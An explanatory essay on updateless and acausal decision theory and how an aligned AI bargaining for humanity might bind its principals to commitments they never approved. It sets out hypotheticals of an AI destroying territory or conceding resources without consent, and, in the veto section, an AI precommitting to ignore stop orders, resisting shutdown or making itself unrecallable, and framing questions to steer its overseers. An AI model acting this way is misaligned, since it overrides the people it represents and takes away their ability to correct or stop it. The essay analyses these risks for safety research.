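# Updateless and acausal commitments an aligned AI might make against its principals' will

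## Representatives, commitments and updateless reasoning

Updateless and acausal commitments are a topic in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. An agent makes one when it binds itself to a course of action because other agents predict what it will do or reason the way it does, even where the action itself will bring about nothing good. AI safety researchers are interested in these commitments because people may one day let AI systems bargain for them. An AI that reasons this way could bind the people it serves to sacrifices or threats they never approved, even while sincerely trying to serve them.

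Suppose humanity has built a very capable AI that wants what people want, and this AI bargains over who gets which stars with other AIs that have similar power but different goals. It adopts two rules. First, it will give up a tenth of humanity's share to any weaker counterpart that would have done the same for humanity if their positions were reversed. Second, if a rival seizes territory past a certain line, the AI will destroy that territory, even at great harm to its own side, because a rival that foresees this will probably keep away. Both rules look good on average. Then the AI meets such a weaker counterpart, and a rival crosses the line anyway, so the AI gives up the tenth and destroys the territory. No human approved either rule, and people would have rejected both if they had voted that morning.

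This is a thought experiment about future systems, and most of the literature behind it is also thought experiments, with some mathematics. The terms need defining first.

### Acting for somebody else

An AI's *principals* are the people it acts for, here humanity or whoever speaks for it. The AI is their *representative*, meaning that it bargains for them and can commit resources or future actions in their name. It is *aligned* if it tries to do what they want. An AI that is aligned in this sense can still disagree with its principals about how to choose under uncertainty or about prior probabilities.

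Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives a small model of the relationship between principals and their representatives. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to hold oil, and each parliament appoints a commission to handle the dispute. A parliament could dictate the commission's exact move, but it trusts the commission's judgment above its own, so it would rather give an instruction such as "make whatever demands you think are best for our country". It may have no idea what the commission will then do. If both commissions send an army with orders to annex the desert, a devastating war follows. This can happen even when both commissions consist of brilliant strategists, because the game has more than one stable outcome and nothing guarantees that they settle on the same one.

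Economists who study delegation mostly worry about agents who pursue their own interests. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no conflicting incentives, so the war does not come from any representative betraying its principal. They also assume that the representatives, once instructed, play the game in the ordinary way and cannot make further binding commitments. If the representatives could make such commitments, their situation would be close to that of humanity's AI among its rivals. That AI is loyal and can bind itself, and its principals told it to do its best without knowing what that would involve.

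A *commitment* is a restriction on one's own later choices that holds even when breaking it would then be better. Commitments are useful because they hold in such cases. A threat won't deter anyone who knows it will be dropped once carrying it out would hurt the threatener. This also gives each side a reason to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, which is how commitment races start. External commitments, such as a contract with a penalty clause, usually involve a document that somebody could have read and vetoed. Commitments can also be internal, when an agent is disposed to follow through, and others may know this about it. Internal commitments matter more here, since an AI could take one on while thinking, without anyone signing a document.

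### Three ways to choose against a copy of oneself

Why would an agent hold itself to something that no longer pays? The answer starts with a dispute over what an agent should take its choice to influence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate the dispute with a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. You and your twin sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that you reason in the same way. Each of you cooperates or defects, and your payoffs are:

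| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) picks the act with the best expected causal effects. Your choice can't affect your twin's, so you treat the twin's choice as fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns you an average of $1,000,000p and defecting earns you $1,000,000p + $1,000. Defecting is therefore $1,000 better for any value of p. Your twin reasons the same way, so you both defect and go home with $1,000.

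An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Learning that you had cooperated would be good news, because it would mean that your twin very probably had too. If the twin matches your choice with probability c, the expected payoff is 1,000,000c for cooperating and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000c for defecting. With these payoffs, EDT favors cooperating whenever c is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

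Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, *functional decision theory* (FDT), on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it. You and your twin are running the same procedure, so either you both cooperate and you get a million, or you both defect and you get a thousand. Under FDT you compare only these two outcomes, and so you cooperate.

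EDT and FDT give the same answer in the twin case but can differ in others. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion makes people both love smoking and get cancer. On the standard version of EDT you should refrain, because taking up smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. (Some refined versions of EDT avoid this result.) On CDT and FDT you should smoke. Whether you have the lesion doesn't depend on your reasoning, but the twin's choice does. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and explain it with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure what the other shows. If one calculator is faulty, its answer is weaker evidence of the other's, but it is still evidence.

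The same goes for prediction. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor with a 99% record has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box that holds $1,000. This has the same structure as the twin case, with the predictor's model of you in place of the twin. Any counterpart that can model a representative well enough is therefore in roughly the same position toward it as the twin is toward you, even if the counterpart isn't a copy.

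In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) compares the two older theories. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that it does a, while a CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set its act to a. He reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus, and he complains that writers keep declaring one theory the better performer without saying how they measure performance. That complaint applies to a good deal of the writing on FDT, where the argument often rests on which agents end up richer.

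### Updateless choice

Cooperating with a twin is still beneficial when you do it, but keeping some of the commitments at issue for a representative plainly is not. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again. Do you pay?

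There are two *policies* to compare. A policy is a full plan that says what to do for each thing one might observe, and here the plans differ only in what they prescribe when Omega asks. Judged *ex ante*, before the toss, refusing is worth $0, since no money moves either way. Paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Judged *ex post*, once the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have bound yourself to the better policy, for instance by signing a contract under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse. In Nesov's setup, you hear of the game only after the toss, so nothing holds you to the payment except your own way of thinking.

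An agent is *updateless* if it follows the policy that was best according to its *prior*, the probabilities it held before taking its observations into account, even after it learns facts that make the policy worse for it. An updateless agent pays the $100 even after the coin lands tails. Agents that follow the usual forms of CDT or EDT refuse, because they update on the tails result and then find that paying neither causes nor indicates anything good. If asked before the toss, though, they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency. This matters for AI because an inconsistent system has an incentive to modify itself.

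The general theory goes back to Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Wei Dai published on the same forum in August of that year, five months after Nesov's post. The name "updateless decision theory" came afterwards, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sense data) and must return an output Y. He then treats the world as a program that calls S. The algorithm looks for all the places where the world-program calls it, or anything logically equivalent to it, with input X, and returns the Y that maximises

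Σ P_Y(E) · U(E),

where E ranges over the possible histories of the worlds it cares about, P_Y(E) is the probability of a history if S returns Y on input X, and U(E) is how good that history is. At no point does the algorithm throw away the worlds that its observations rule out. In Dai's version of the mugging (he has Omega ask on heads) the AI starts with $100. Paying gives it $0 in one world and $10,100 in the other, $5,050 on average, and refusing gives it $100 in both. The gap is the same $4,950.

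An updateless agent still uses evidence. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls, from which the AI predicts each draw. The best policy is to give red a probability of 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on, just as an agent that updated in the ordinary way would. Observations are inputs to the policy, but they never change the standpoint from which the agent judges it. This makes a difference only when the agent's choice in one possible situation affects its payoffs in another, as happens when somebody predicts its behavior.

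Dai's algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to guess what follows logically from its own output. He acknowledged that he did not know how this subroutine would work, or how to translate human preferences into preferences over programs. Talk of an AI "running" updateless decision theory therefore refers to an incomplete idealisation.

An updateless agent's choice depends heavily on its prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, that gives you $10,000 only if you would not have paid Omega. If you face No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the paying policy is worth 4,950(1 − p) and the refusing policy 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Two updateless agents with identical values can therefore disagree about whether to pay the $100 because their priors differ about which beings exist. Later observations will not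 resolve the disagreement, since each agent keeps judging its policy by its original prior. A representative and its principals could disagree in the same way.

Other commenters raised the stakes. In one version, Omega demands that you kill 15 people. In another, it asks you to blow up this Hubble volume, roughly the part of the universe we can observe, because if the coin had landed the other way, it would have filled ten such volumes with whatever humanity would want on reflection. The expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 volumes, calculated the same way as in the $100 case. One commenter replied that at these stakes you should sooner conclude that you have gone insane than that Omega is real. That seems right for a person, but it is less reassuring for a capable AI with good grounds for its beliefs about other agents. As another commenter pointed out, it also leaves open what you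 should do if you are sane. The exchange was half a joke, but in it one agent's updateless choice ends everybody's future for a benefit that exists only in a world that didn't happen.

### Trade without contact

Acausal reasoning and updateless reasoning often occur together, though neither implies the other. An EDT agent reasons acausally when it cooperates with its twin, but it is not updateless, because it refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. A relation between two agents is acausal when it rests on prediction or similarity, and the agents neither communicate nor affect each other.

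Caspar Oesterheld, adapting an example by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, imagines a letter that goes out to 20 people who cannot confer. Each of them can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or take $5 for themselves. If all 20 reason alike and give, each receives $38. If all 20 reason alike and take, each receives $5. Acausal trade extends the thought to agents who are not alike and who want different things. It goes roughly like this:

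1. Agent A, thinking about what else might exist, concludes that there may be an agent B that it can never contact. B wants something that A can supply cheaply, and the reverse holds too.
2. A models how B decides. B, for its part, models how A decides.
3. A sees that B will supply what A wants if B expects A to do likewise, and B sees the same about A.
4. Each acts as the other would want, on that condition.

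Suppose A gives up c by doing its favour and gains b if B does the favour A hopes for. Let q₁ be the probability A assigns to B delivering if A delivers, and q₀ the probability if A does not. The trade is worth making when (q₁ − q₀)b > c. If c is 1 and b is 10, A's own conduct has to shift its estimate of B's conduct by more than ten percentage points. The shift is 100 points if B is A's perfect twin. It is always zero if A is a CDT agent, because A's act has no effect on B, so such an agent never trades.

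The obvious objection is that A should let B deliver and then back out, since A would face no court or loss of reputation. This fails if B predicts A well, because B will have foreseen the backing out and delivered nothing. The trade therefore has demanding requirements. Each side must accurately predict a mind it cannot inspect. A also needs some reason to believe that B exists and that B rewards agents who keep the bargain, not agents who do the opposite. Whether an AI could ever have enough evidence to concede anything to agents it cannot observe is a large, separate question. Nobody has demonstrated an acausal trade between distant agents, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

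### What makes a choice right, and how an agent chooses

These questions could matter in practice even if CDT is the correct theory, or developers believe it is, because an agent's decision procedure can differ from the correct decision theory. A *decision theory*, in the strict sense, is an account of what makes a choice right, while a *decision procedure* is how an agent actually makes its choices. Similarly, someone who thinks that only consequences matter morally may still do best by keeping promises without calculating.

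Even a CDT agent can have reason to commit itself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares describe offering one a binding precommitment to take one box in Newcomb's problem, before the predictor has made her prediction. The agent accepts, because signing now will *cause* the predictor to fill the box. An AI that judged everything by causal effects, and expected other powerful agents to study it, would have the same reason to rewrite itself so that it sticks to its policies. This wouldn't make it fully updateless, because it would have no reason to honour predictions made before the rewrite. In later bargains, though, it would behave much like an agent that had accepted an updateless theory from the start.

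Some philosophers deliberately separate the question of which choice is rational from the question of which disposition is best to have. In a variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you can see the million dollars and must decide whether to leave the extra $1,000. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that taking both is rational because you are then certain to be $1,000 better off. He grants that most people who choose rationally in this case leave with $1,000, while nearly all the irrational ones leave with a million. On such a view, you might well want to be, or to build, something irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They think a predictor who responds only to what you will do is treating you fairly, and that a rule that reliably leaves its followers poorer is a bad account of rationality. The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*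 reaches the same behaviour without changing decision theory, by treating paying Omega as cooperating with your past self.

A representative's principals could face this risk even while philosophers disagree about updateless theories. An AI might keep disadvantageous policies because it accepts such a theory, because it found an updateless procedure useful, or because its training happened to leave it with one.

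Telling the AI to defer to its makers doesn't help much either. A comment under Dai's post suggests that the AI should do what its creator would want, with no special exceptions. Given unlimited time, the creator could write a giant table of the best output for every input the AI might meet, and the AI should act as that table would direct. The entry for Omega's request is "pay", because paying had the higher expected value *when the creator wrote the AI*. After the toss, the creator may want to keep the $100, but an updateless AI will still act on the earlier preference.

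### The central argument

So there is room between sharing people's values and doing what they would accept. The $4,950 calculation shows, for an idealised agent, that a policy can be good from the prior and bad in the situation that actually arises. It cannot show that real systems will reason this way, that the policies in question would be grave ones, or that people would have no means of stopping them. Those are separate claims, and the argument that an aligned AI might bind humanity against its will needs all of them:

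1. The representative is aligned: it shares its principals' values and tries to do what they want.
2. It reasons updatelessly or acausally, whether because it accepts such a theory or because it follows such a procedure.
3. Reasoning in this way commits it to policies that are very costly for its principals in some situations that may arise.
4. The principals would refuse some of these policies, either when the cost falls due or beforehand, had anyone asked them.
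5. The principals cannot undo the commitments once the representative has made them.

Therefore an aligned representative can bind its principals to outcomes that they reject and cannot escape.

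## When principals reject a commitment and whether they can withdraw it

The fourth premise of that argument is that the principals would refuse some of their representative's policies. This is trivially true if refusing means wishing afterwards that one had chosen differently. Almost anyone who has just watched Omega's coin land tails would rather keep the $100. Similarly, a woman who insures her house and never has a fire would like her premiums back, but she has no complaint against the broker who sold her the insurance. The charge that an AI bound people against their will therefore requires a stricter definition of refusal.

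Principals *reject* a commitment, at a given time and on given information, if they would choose another available policy when asked at that time and told that information. The question has to include the alternatives. People will all say no if you ask whether they want to hand over $100 for nothing, but some will choose to pay if you ask them to choose between a policy that pays Omega on tails and one that doesn't. When the principals are humanity as a whole, they will also disagree with one another, so "they reject it" has to mean that whoever may legitimately speak for them would say no.

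### Regret and misrepresentation

Suppose two groups of people each have an AI that pays Omega on tails. Before the toss, both groups read the terms. The first worked out the average gain of $4,950 and decided that the AI should pay, while the second decided against it. The coin lands tails, both AIs pay, and both groups want their money back. Their complaints sound identical, but the first group only had bad luck with a bet they chose, whereas the second group's AI gambled with their money against their wishes.

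Even if the coin lands heads and the second group is delighted to be $10,000 richer, its AI still staked $100 on a bet the group had turned down.

| Before the toss, terms understood | After the toss | What an AI that follows the paying policy has done |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Represented them |
| Accept | Refuse | Represented them, and they regret the result |
| Refuse | Accept | Misrepresented them, with a lucky result |
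| Refuse | Refuse | Misrepresented them |

*When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, makes a similar distinction. It counts a conflict as "unendorsed" if the human principal would not have endorsed it on reflection when the AI was deployed, regardless of whether a human endorses it when the AI decides to fight. By this standard, only the second group has a grievance.

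Principals can also answer before the toss without understanding the terms. A parliament says yes in this way when it tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country. The instruction authorises the commission to use its judgment, but it is poor evidence that the parliament would accept every policy the commission might choose. An uninformed no is equally weak evidence, since people who turn Omega down before doing the calculation might change their minds afterwards. What counts is the answer they would give if they understood. This standard is dangerous because a representative could dismiss any objection as a failure to understand. Understanding therefore has to mean that people can state the terms and the worst case, without also having to share the representative's prior or decision theory.

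An objection counts as regret only if the principals had already allowed for the news that prompted it. If the first group learns that the coin came up tails, it has learned which of two foreseen outcomes occurred. But if it learns that the terms left something out, such as a second being that was punishing everyone who pays, its earlier agreement was uninformed and it may have a real complaint. The principals themselves can also change, since a commitment might fall due two centuries later, when everyone who endorsed it is dead. Whether their descendants inherit the endorsement, as they inherit public debt, is a question for political philosophy, not decision theory.

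### Grounds for refusing

People could turn down the same policy for quite different reasons, and the reason matters because it suggests what went wrong.

Principals might reject a commitment because their values differ from the ones the AI attributed to them. In the version of the mugging where Omega asks you to blow up this Hubble volume, the expected gain of 4.5 volumes assumes that ten volumes are ten times as good as one. People who think the death of everyone now alive is worse than the loss of any number of future worlds will reject that assumption. If their AI went ahead, it would have misread their values, an ordinary mistake it might have avoided by asking.

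A difference in priors is harder to resolve. Suppose the AI assigns a 10% probability to facing No-mega, the being that rewards people who would not have paid Omega, while its principals assign 50%. Under the AI's prior, paying is worth $4,455 and refusing is worth $1,000. Under the principals' prior, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000. Neither side has made an arithmetic error, and they may want exactly the same things.

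Disagreement over decision theory matters when the principals had no chance to sign up to the policy beforehand, which is less often than one might expect. As in Newcomb's problem, principals who follow CDT would happily sign up in advance, provided Omega has not yet made its prediction. If the coin then lands tails, they will regret signing but have no other complaint. If they first hear of the game after the toss, they will reject the policy outright, because signing no longer causes anything.

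Some people will accept all the numbers and still reject the commitment, because they don't want anyone to kill 15 people in their name to improve their odds. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* felt less uncomfortable with that demand when he imagined a world in which many people faced such dilemmas, and he concluded that part of what had felt like an ethical constraint was a social one. That may be true of many moral limits, but an AI that expects its principals' objections to fade on reflection is still relying on its own prediction of what they would conclude.

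Finally, principals may object simply because nobody asked them. Another commenter under the same post imagined a lottery company that sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and comes to your house with two tickets left. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Some commenters thought you owed Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others said you might pay him for the sake of the friendship, which gives you no reason to pay Omega, or pointed out that Bob might have given you the prize whether or not you were willing to repay him. Even if you think the purchase was sensible, you may still object that Bob made it without asking you.

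If informed principals refused a commitment beforehand on any of the first four grounds, an AI that makes it anyway fails to represent them. Not consulting them is also a failure, even if they would have agreed on the merits, but its seriousness depends heavily on the stakes. Every delegate makes some choices that nobody reviews, and a parliament that wanted to review all of a commission's choices would have no use for the commission. But few people would accept an AI giving away a tenth of humanity's share of the stars without consulting them.

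### Commitments with no date of adoption

In most of these cases, someone could have asked the principals about the commitment before the coin toss. But an updateless AI can also hold itself to commitments that no one could ever have asked them about beforehand.

The AI from the opening example gives up a tenth to a weaker counterpart because that counterpart would have done the same with the positions reversed. If the AI is thoroughly updateless, its prior leaves out that humans turned out to be the stronger side, along with everything humans have told it about what they would accept. From that standpoint, humanity might just as easily have been the weaker side, so a policy of giving looks good. When the AI later meets the counterpart, it works out which policy was best from the prior, finds that this policy gives up the tenth, and treats the matter as settled before the meeting, so it never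 decides to make a commitment.

The principals never had a chance to veto this concession. Before the AI existed, there was no commitment to object to. While the developers were building it, they could have built a different kind of agent, but they could not have ruled out this particular concession, because nobody had yet worked out that the AI's reasoning led there. By the time the AI worked it out, it already considered itself committed, and it treated the principals' objection as another observation that did not change its prior. When an agent signs a contract, its principals can complain that it should have consulted them before signing, but an updateless policy has no equivalent moment.

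The LessWrong post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* gives a purer example. You are an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Omega tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and you confirm this yourself. Because the digit is odd, Omega has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and has put you in charge. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and an agent that cares only about staples would have been in charge. The staple agent now asks you to hand over the universe, arguing that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which whichever of you got control gave it to the other.

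If you treat the digit of pi as a coin toss, the deal replaces a 50% chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips with a 50% chance of 10²⁰, which is ten billion times better. But accepting now means there will be no paperclips at all, and the world in which you would have been compensated was never possible, because the digits of pi could not have been different. If we replace paperclips with human values, an AI that accepts this argument gives away everything people care about because of a mathematical fact that it was once possible not to know.

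A designer might choose such an algorithm deliberately. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which describes itself as very speculative and probably confused, discusses a puzzle by Wei Dai in which you must write the decision algorithm before you have the computing power to work out the digit. The post argues that if you think odd and even are equally likely, you probably want an algorithm that pays up even when somebody shows it a proof. In that version, a person knowingly accepted the risk on a particular date, whereas nobody has accepted it if an AI adopts the ignorant standpoint by itself.

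Not everybody thinks the paperclip agent should hand over the universe. One reply in the discussion was that the loser has leverage only while the winner doesn't know it has won, because a winner who knows has no reason to give up the prize. Stuart Armstrong, in a series of LessWrong posts on acausal trade, rejects bargains with agents who might have existed but do not. He argues that once you exist, such a bargain is never profitable: "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." An agent that refuses therefore never has a reason to change its mind. He allows exceptions, for instance if you can't tell whether you are in a simulation, or if a large network of agents enforces the bargain. But people are not idealised FDT agents, he says, so neither they nor the agents they create have to honour these deals.

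Armstrong's argument gives people a good reason not to build such an AI on purpose, but it doesn't help them much if they have already built one that disagrees. The AI will probably reply that its principals would have agreed if someone could have asked them before they knew their own position. That may be true, but Bob could say the same about his lottery ticket, and it doesn't mean that anyone actually agreed.

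The claim that these commitments have no date holds only for an ideal agent that simply has the best policy from the prior. Any AI that people could actually build would have to work out which policy that is, using limited computing power and ideas that came largely from its training. It would reach its conclusion at a particular time, and the conclusion could be wrong. When such an AI announces that it has always been committed, it has just formed an opinion, which its principals could contest if they heard about it before the AI acted on it. The remaining difficulty is that the AI might not regard their objection as relevant.

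### Why principals might not want a veto

A veto would let the principals cancel any commitment when they learned of it, but people in a negotiation often do better without one. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) analyses tactics that rest on a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a company, which sends an agent with authority to pay no more than $16,000, and the company's board cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, he will take the $16,000, unless he has already committed himself to a price of $19,000. The company gets the lower price because its board is unavailable. If the agent could phone the directors, the seller would tell him to ask them for more money.

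Schelling (1980) writes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that using a bargaining agent strengthens a commitment if the agent's instructions are hard or impossible to change and the other side can see this. A messenger with a final offer has the same advantage if his principal has sent him too far away to receive new orders before time runs out. Schelling also describes the opposite case, in which the terms of a negotiation leave a committed party an "out" and the other side, knowing this, holds firm until the party uses it.

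A right of release also gives the other side someone new to pressure. In another of Schelling's examples, the house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If humanity can release its AI from a commitment to carry out a threat, a rival will likewise pressure humanity instead of arguing with the AI.

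To see how much a veto weakens a threat, return to the rival that may cross a line in space. Suppose that it gains 10 if it crosses and nobody responds, and loses 30 if the AI destroys the territory as promised. If the rival expects the principals to stop the AI with probability v, crossing is worth

10v − 30(1 − v) = 40v − 30,

which is negative only while v is below 75%. A veto that the principals would seldom use therefore leaves the threat working. But the commitments at issue here are ones that appall the principals, and if the rival can foresee that they will be appalled, it can count on the veto and cross.

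Promises lose their force in the same way. If the principals keep the right to cancel the payment to Omega on tails, and Omega foresees that they will use it, Omega pays nothing on heads and the policy's value falls from $4,950 to $0. A veto over concessions has the opposite effect, because it makes refusals more convincing. Schelling notes that an executive negotiating under limits set by the legislature can hold a firm position if everyone can see that the legislature won't reconvene in time to change the law. Similarly, an AI that must hold a vote of its principals before conceding anything important can refuse more convincingly than one that can concede on its own. So people could strictly control what their AI concedes without losing bargaining strength. Control weakens their position mainly when they want to be able to call off threats or back out of promises.

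Inflexible agents can also harm both sides. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, studies a two-period model in which both parties make offers at the same time, which he takes to describe a principal whose agent has limited flexibility. If the players are patient enough, the efficient outcomes conflict with forward induction, the assumption that players read each other's past moves as rational choices. Bargaining through such agents can therefore cause delay that hurts both sides. Schelling also lists the risk that a party will commit itself to a position the other side cannot accept, leaving them without a deal.

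An updateless AI could create a further problem for principals who did keep a veto. An order to stop is one of the things the AI might observe, so its policy already covers how to respond to one. From its prior, before any rival has crossed a line, the AI compares the policy "carry out the threat unless my principals object" with the policy "carry out the threat whatever they say". The second policy deters rivals who expect the principals to object, so it may well come out ahead. If it does, the AI will have concluded that it should ignore orders to stop in this kind of case before the principals give one. Shutting the AI down might work where orders do not, but an AI that foresaw a shutdown would have reason to set up the response so that it could not stop it. People already do this on a small scale. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and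 lock.

Whether updateless reasoning leads to this result depends on what the AI cares about. If the AI gives enough weight to its principals being able to stop it, as something they want for its own sake, then obeying them will be the better policy even when judged from the prior. The principals would then have a weaker negotiator but could still veto its commitments, and many people would accept that trade. The danger is an AI that cares about what people want to get from a negotiation but overlooks that they also want to stay in charge of it.

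### What the law does with unauthorised bargains

The common law of agency and the law of treaties both hold some principals to deals they never authorised, so that others can rely on what representatives promise. In agency law, an agent has actual authority if the principal's words or conduct give the agent good reason to think that the principal wants the act done. The agent has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead the other party to think so. Either kind binds the principal. Without either, the principal generally owes nothing unless she ratifies the act by adopting it afterwards with knowledge of the important facts. Treaty law gives states even less room. Under Article 46 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't escape a treaty because its representative broke domestic rules about who may conclude one, unless the violation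 was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith.

The comparison fails for an AI with acausal commitments, mainly because legal rules settle only what a principal owes. A court can declare that she owes nothing, but an AI that considers itself committed will act regardless. Apparent authority also requires that the principal misled the other party by her own conduct, whereas an acausal counterpart relies on its own model of the AI and may never have received any signal from humanity. Ratification lets a principal adopt or disown an act only after it is complete, which helps her little if her territory is already in ruins. The exception in Article 46 does carry over in one respect. A counterpart that understands the AI well enough to predict it could probably also tell that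 no human approved the policy, so it would have a poor claim to have relied on the AI's authority in good faith.

### Consulting principals beforehand

If a veto after the fact would do too much harm, the AI could ask its principals before it commits. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as the main reason to doubt that an AI that tries to do what its overseers want will start conflicts they would not endorse. Such an AI should check its understanding of their preferences when it can, especially before doing anything irreversible. On the group's analysis, an unendorsed conflict between AIs of this kind requires both that some AI lacks a skill needed for cooperation or misunderstands its overseers' preferences, and that consultation fails to prevent the conflict, so consultation is a real safeguard. For example, an AI that misread people's values about this Hubble volume would correct its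 mistake by asking them a single question.

People can also knowingly agree to risky bargains in advance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares futures in which people make deals before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, with a future in which they make none. In the future without early deals, nobody can insure against losing, and once one power has pulled ahead, it is too late to negotiate. Such insurance has the same logic as Omega's offer, since each party agrees to give something up if it wins in exchange for something if it loses. But the parties and date of these agreements would be known, and the parties could read the terms before signing. Even so, enforcement might depend partly on AI systems that commit themselves to the terms.

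Consulting the principals helps less with the commitments that worry people most, partly because there may not be time. A rival AI may act within seconds, while a parliament takes weeks, and a counterpart that wanted to keep humans out could set a short deadline. The principals could give the AI standing instructions for emergencies, but they would have to write these without knowing the details, so they would still be leaving the decision to the AI's judgment.

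Distance can have the same effect. If the AI is negotiating near the closest star beyond the Sun, about four light-years away, it would wait more than eight years for the answer to a question. The principals might also be dead or under attack, perhaps because of the conflict the AI wants to ask about. A rule against doing anything drastic without approval would then stop the AI from making a concession that could end the conflict, just as it would stop it from making a threat. The AI could also put itself out of reach deliberately. A representative that can't be recalled can drive a harder bargain, so one that cares about results has some reason to make itself impossible to recall.

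Even principals who are available and have plenty of time may be unable to judge a commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk separates preferences about outcomes, such as how bad a particular conflict would be, from preferences about how to reason through a complicated bargaining problem. People can often state the first kind. It is much less clear which prior they would tell an AI to use for agents that nobody has observed, and there may be no experiment that could show them they had chosen badly. They would also depend on the AI to explain the question. An AI could truthfully describe the mugging as a gain of $4,950 on average, or as a plan to give away $100 when doing so achieves nothing. Principals would probably answer differently depending on the description, so an AI that chooses it has a good deal of influence over what it is told to do. The Center accordingly lists the corruption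 of AI-assisted deliberation about bargaining among the problems it wants researchers to work on.

Asking the principals can also change the negotiation, because a rival that knows the AI will consult them can design its threats to frighten them. Schelling observes that a racketeer can't sell protection if he can't find his customer at home, and that a time lock on a bank vault protects the staff because they couldn't open it under any threat. An AI that must tell humanity about every threat ensures that threats always reach the people they are meant to frighten. Schelling's tariff negotiators avoid this by having narrow instructions. If their instructions cover only cheese and automobiles and don't allow them to take notice of anything else, they can't respond to a threat to raise some other tariff.

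The timing of the question matters for the same reason. If the AI asks after it has learned which position its principals are in, they will give the answer that suits that position, and a predictor that foresaw this will have treated them accordingly. If it asks before anyone knows, it has to present a policy for situations nobody has yet imagined, and people can't judge such a policy well. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests, as one measure, that overseers forbid some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. An AI that never thinks about such agents can't discover that it owes them anything. But its overseers would have to decide what to forbid without knowing what the AI would have learned from that reasoning.

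## Commitment races

An AI might not take the time to consult its principals because of outside pressures, such as a rival's deadline or a signal that takes years to arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's LessWrong post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes a pressure that comes from the AI's own reasoning. Agents that look only at consequences gain by committing before they have learned much about one another, so they tend to commit earlier than is good for any of them. Kokotajlo described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and he did not think that disaster was the default outcome. But by September 2020, he ranked the problem among the most important ones to think about.

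### Bullies and cowards

The argument is about *consequentialists*, which Kokotajlo defines more narrowly than moral philosophers do, as agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Suppose a gangster has arranged things so that a shopkeeper will lose more by refusing him than by paying him. A consequentialist shopkeeper treats that loss like a rise in rent, and it makes no difference to her that the gangster created it to get money out of her.

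Kokotajlo calls a consequentialist agent a coward because it gives in to credible threats, and a bully because it makes threats whenever it expects the victim to yield without retaliating. When two consequentialists meet, the one that commits first does better, since the other adapts to the commitment. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, a consequentialist in the other car swerves.

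Among people, reputation usually limits this. A child who hands over lunch money today will probably have to hand it over tomorrow, so even a consequentialist child might refuse. But reputation matters less when a single encounter is important enough, or when the parties don't expect to deal with anyone who will hear about it. Both conditions might hold for two AIs dividing up the stars.

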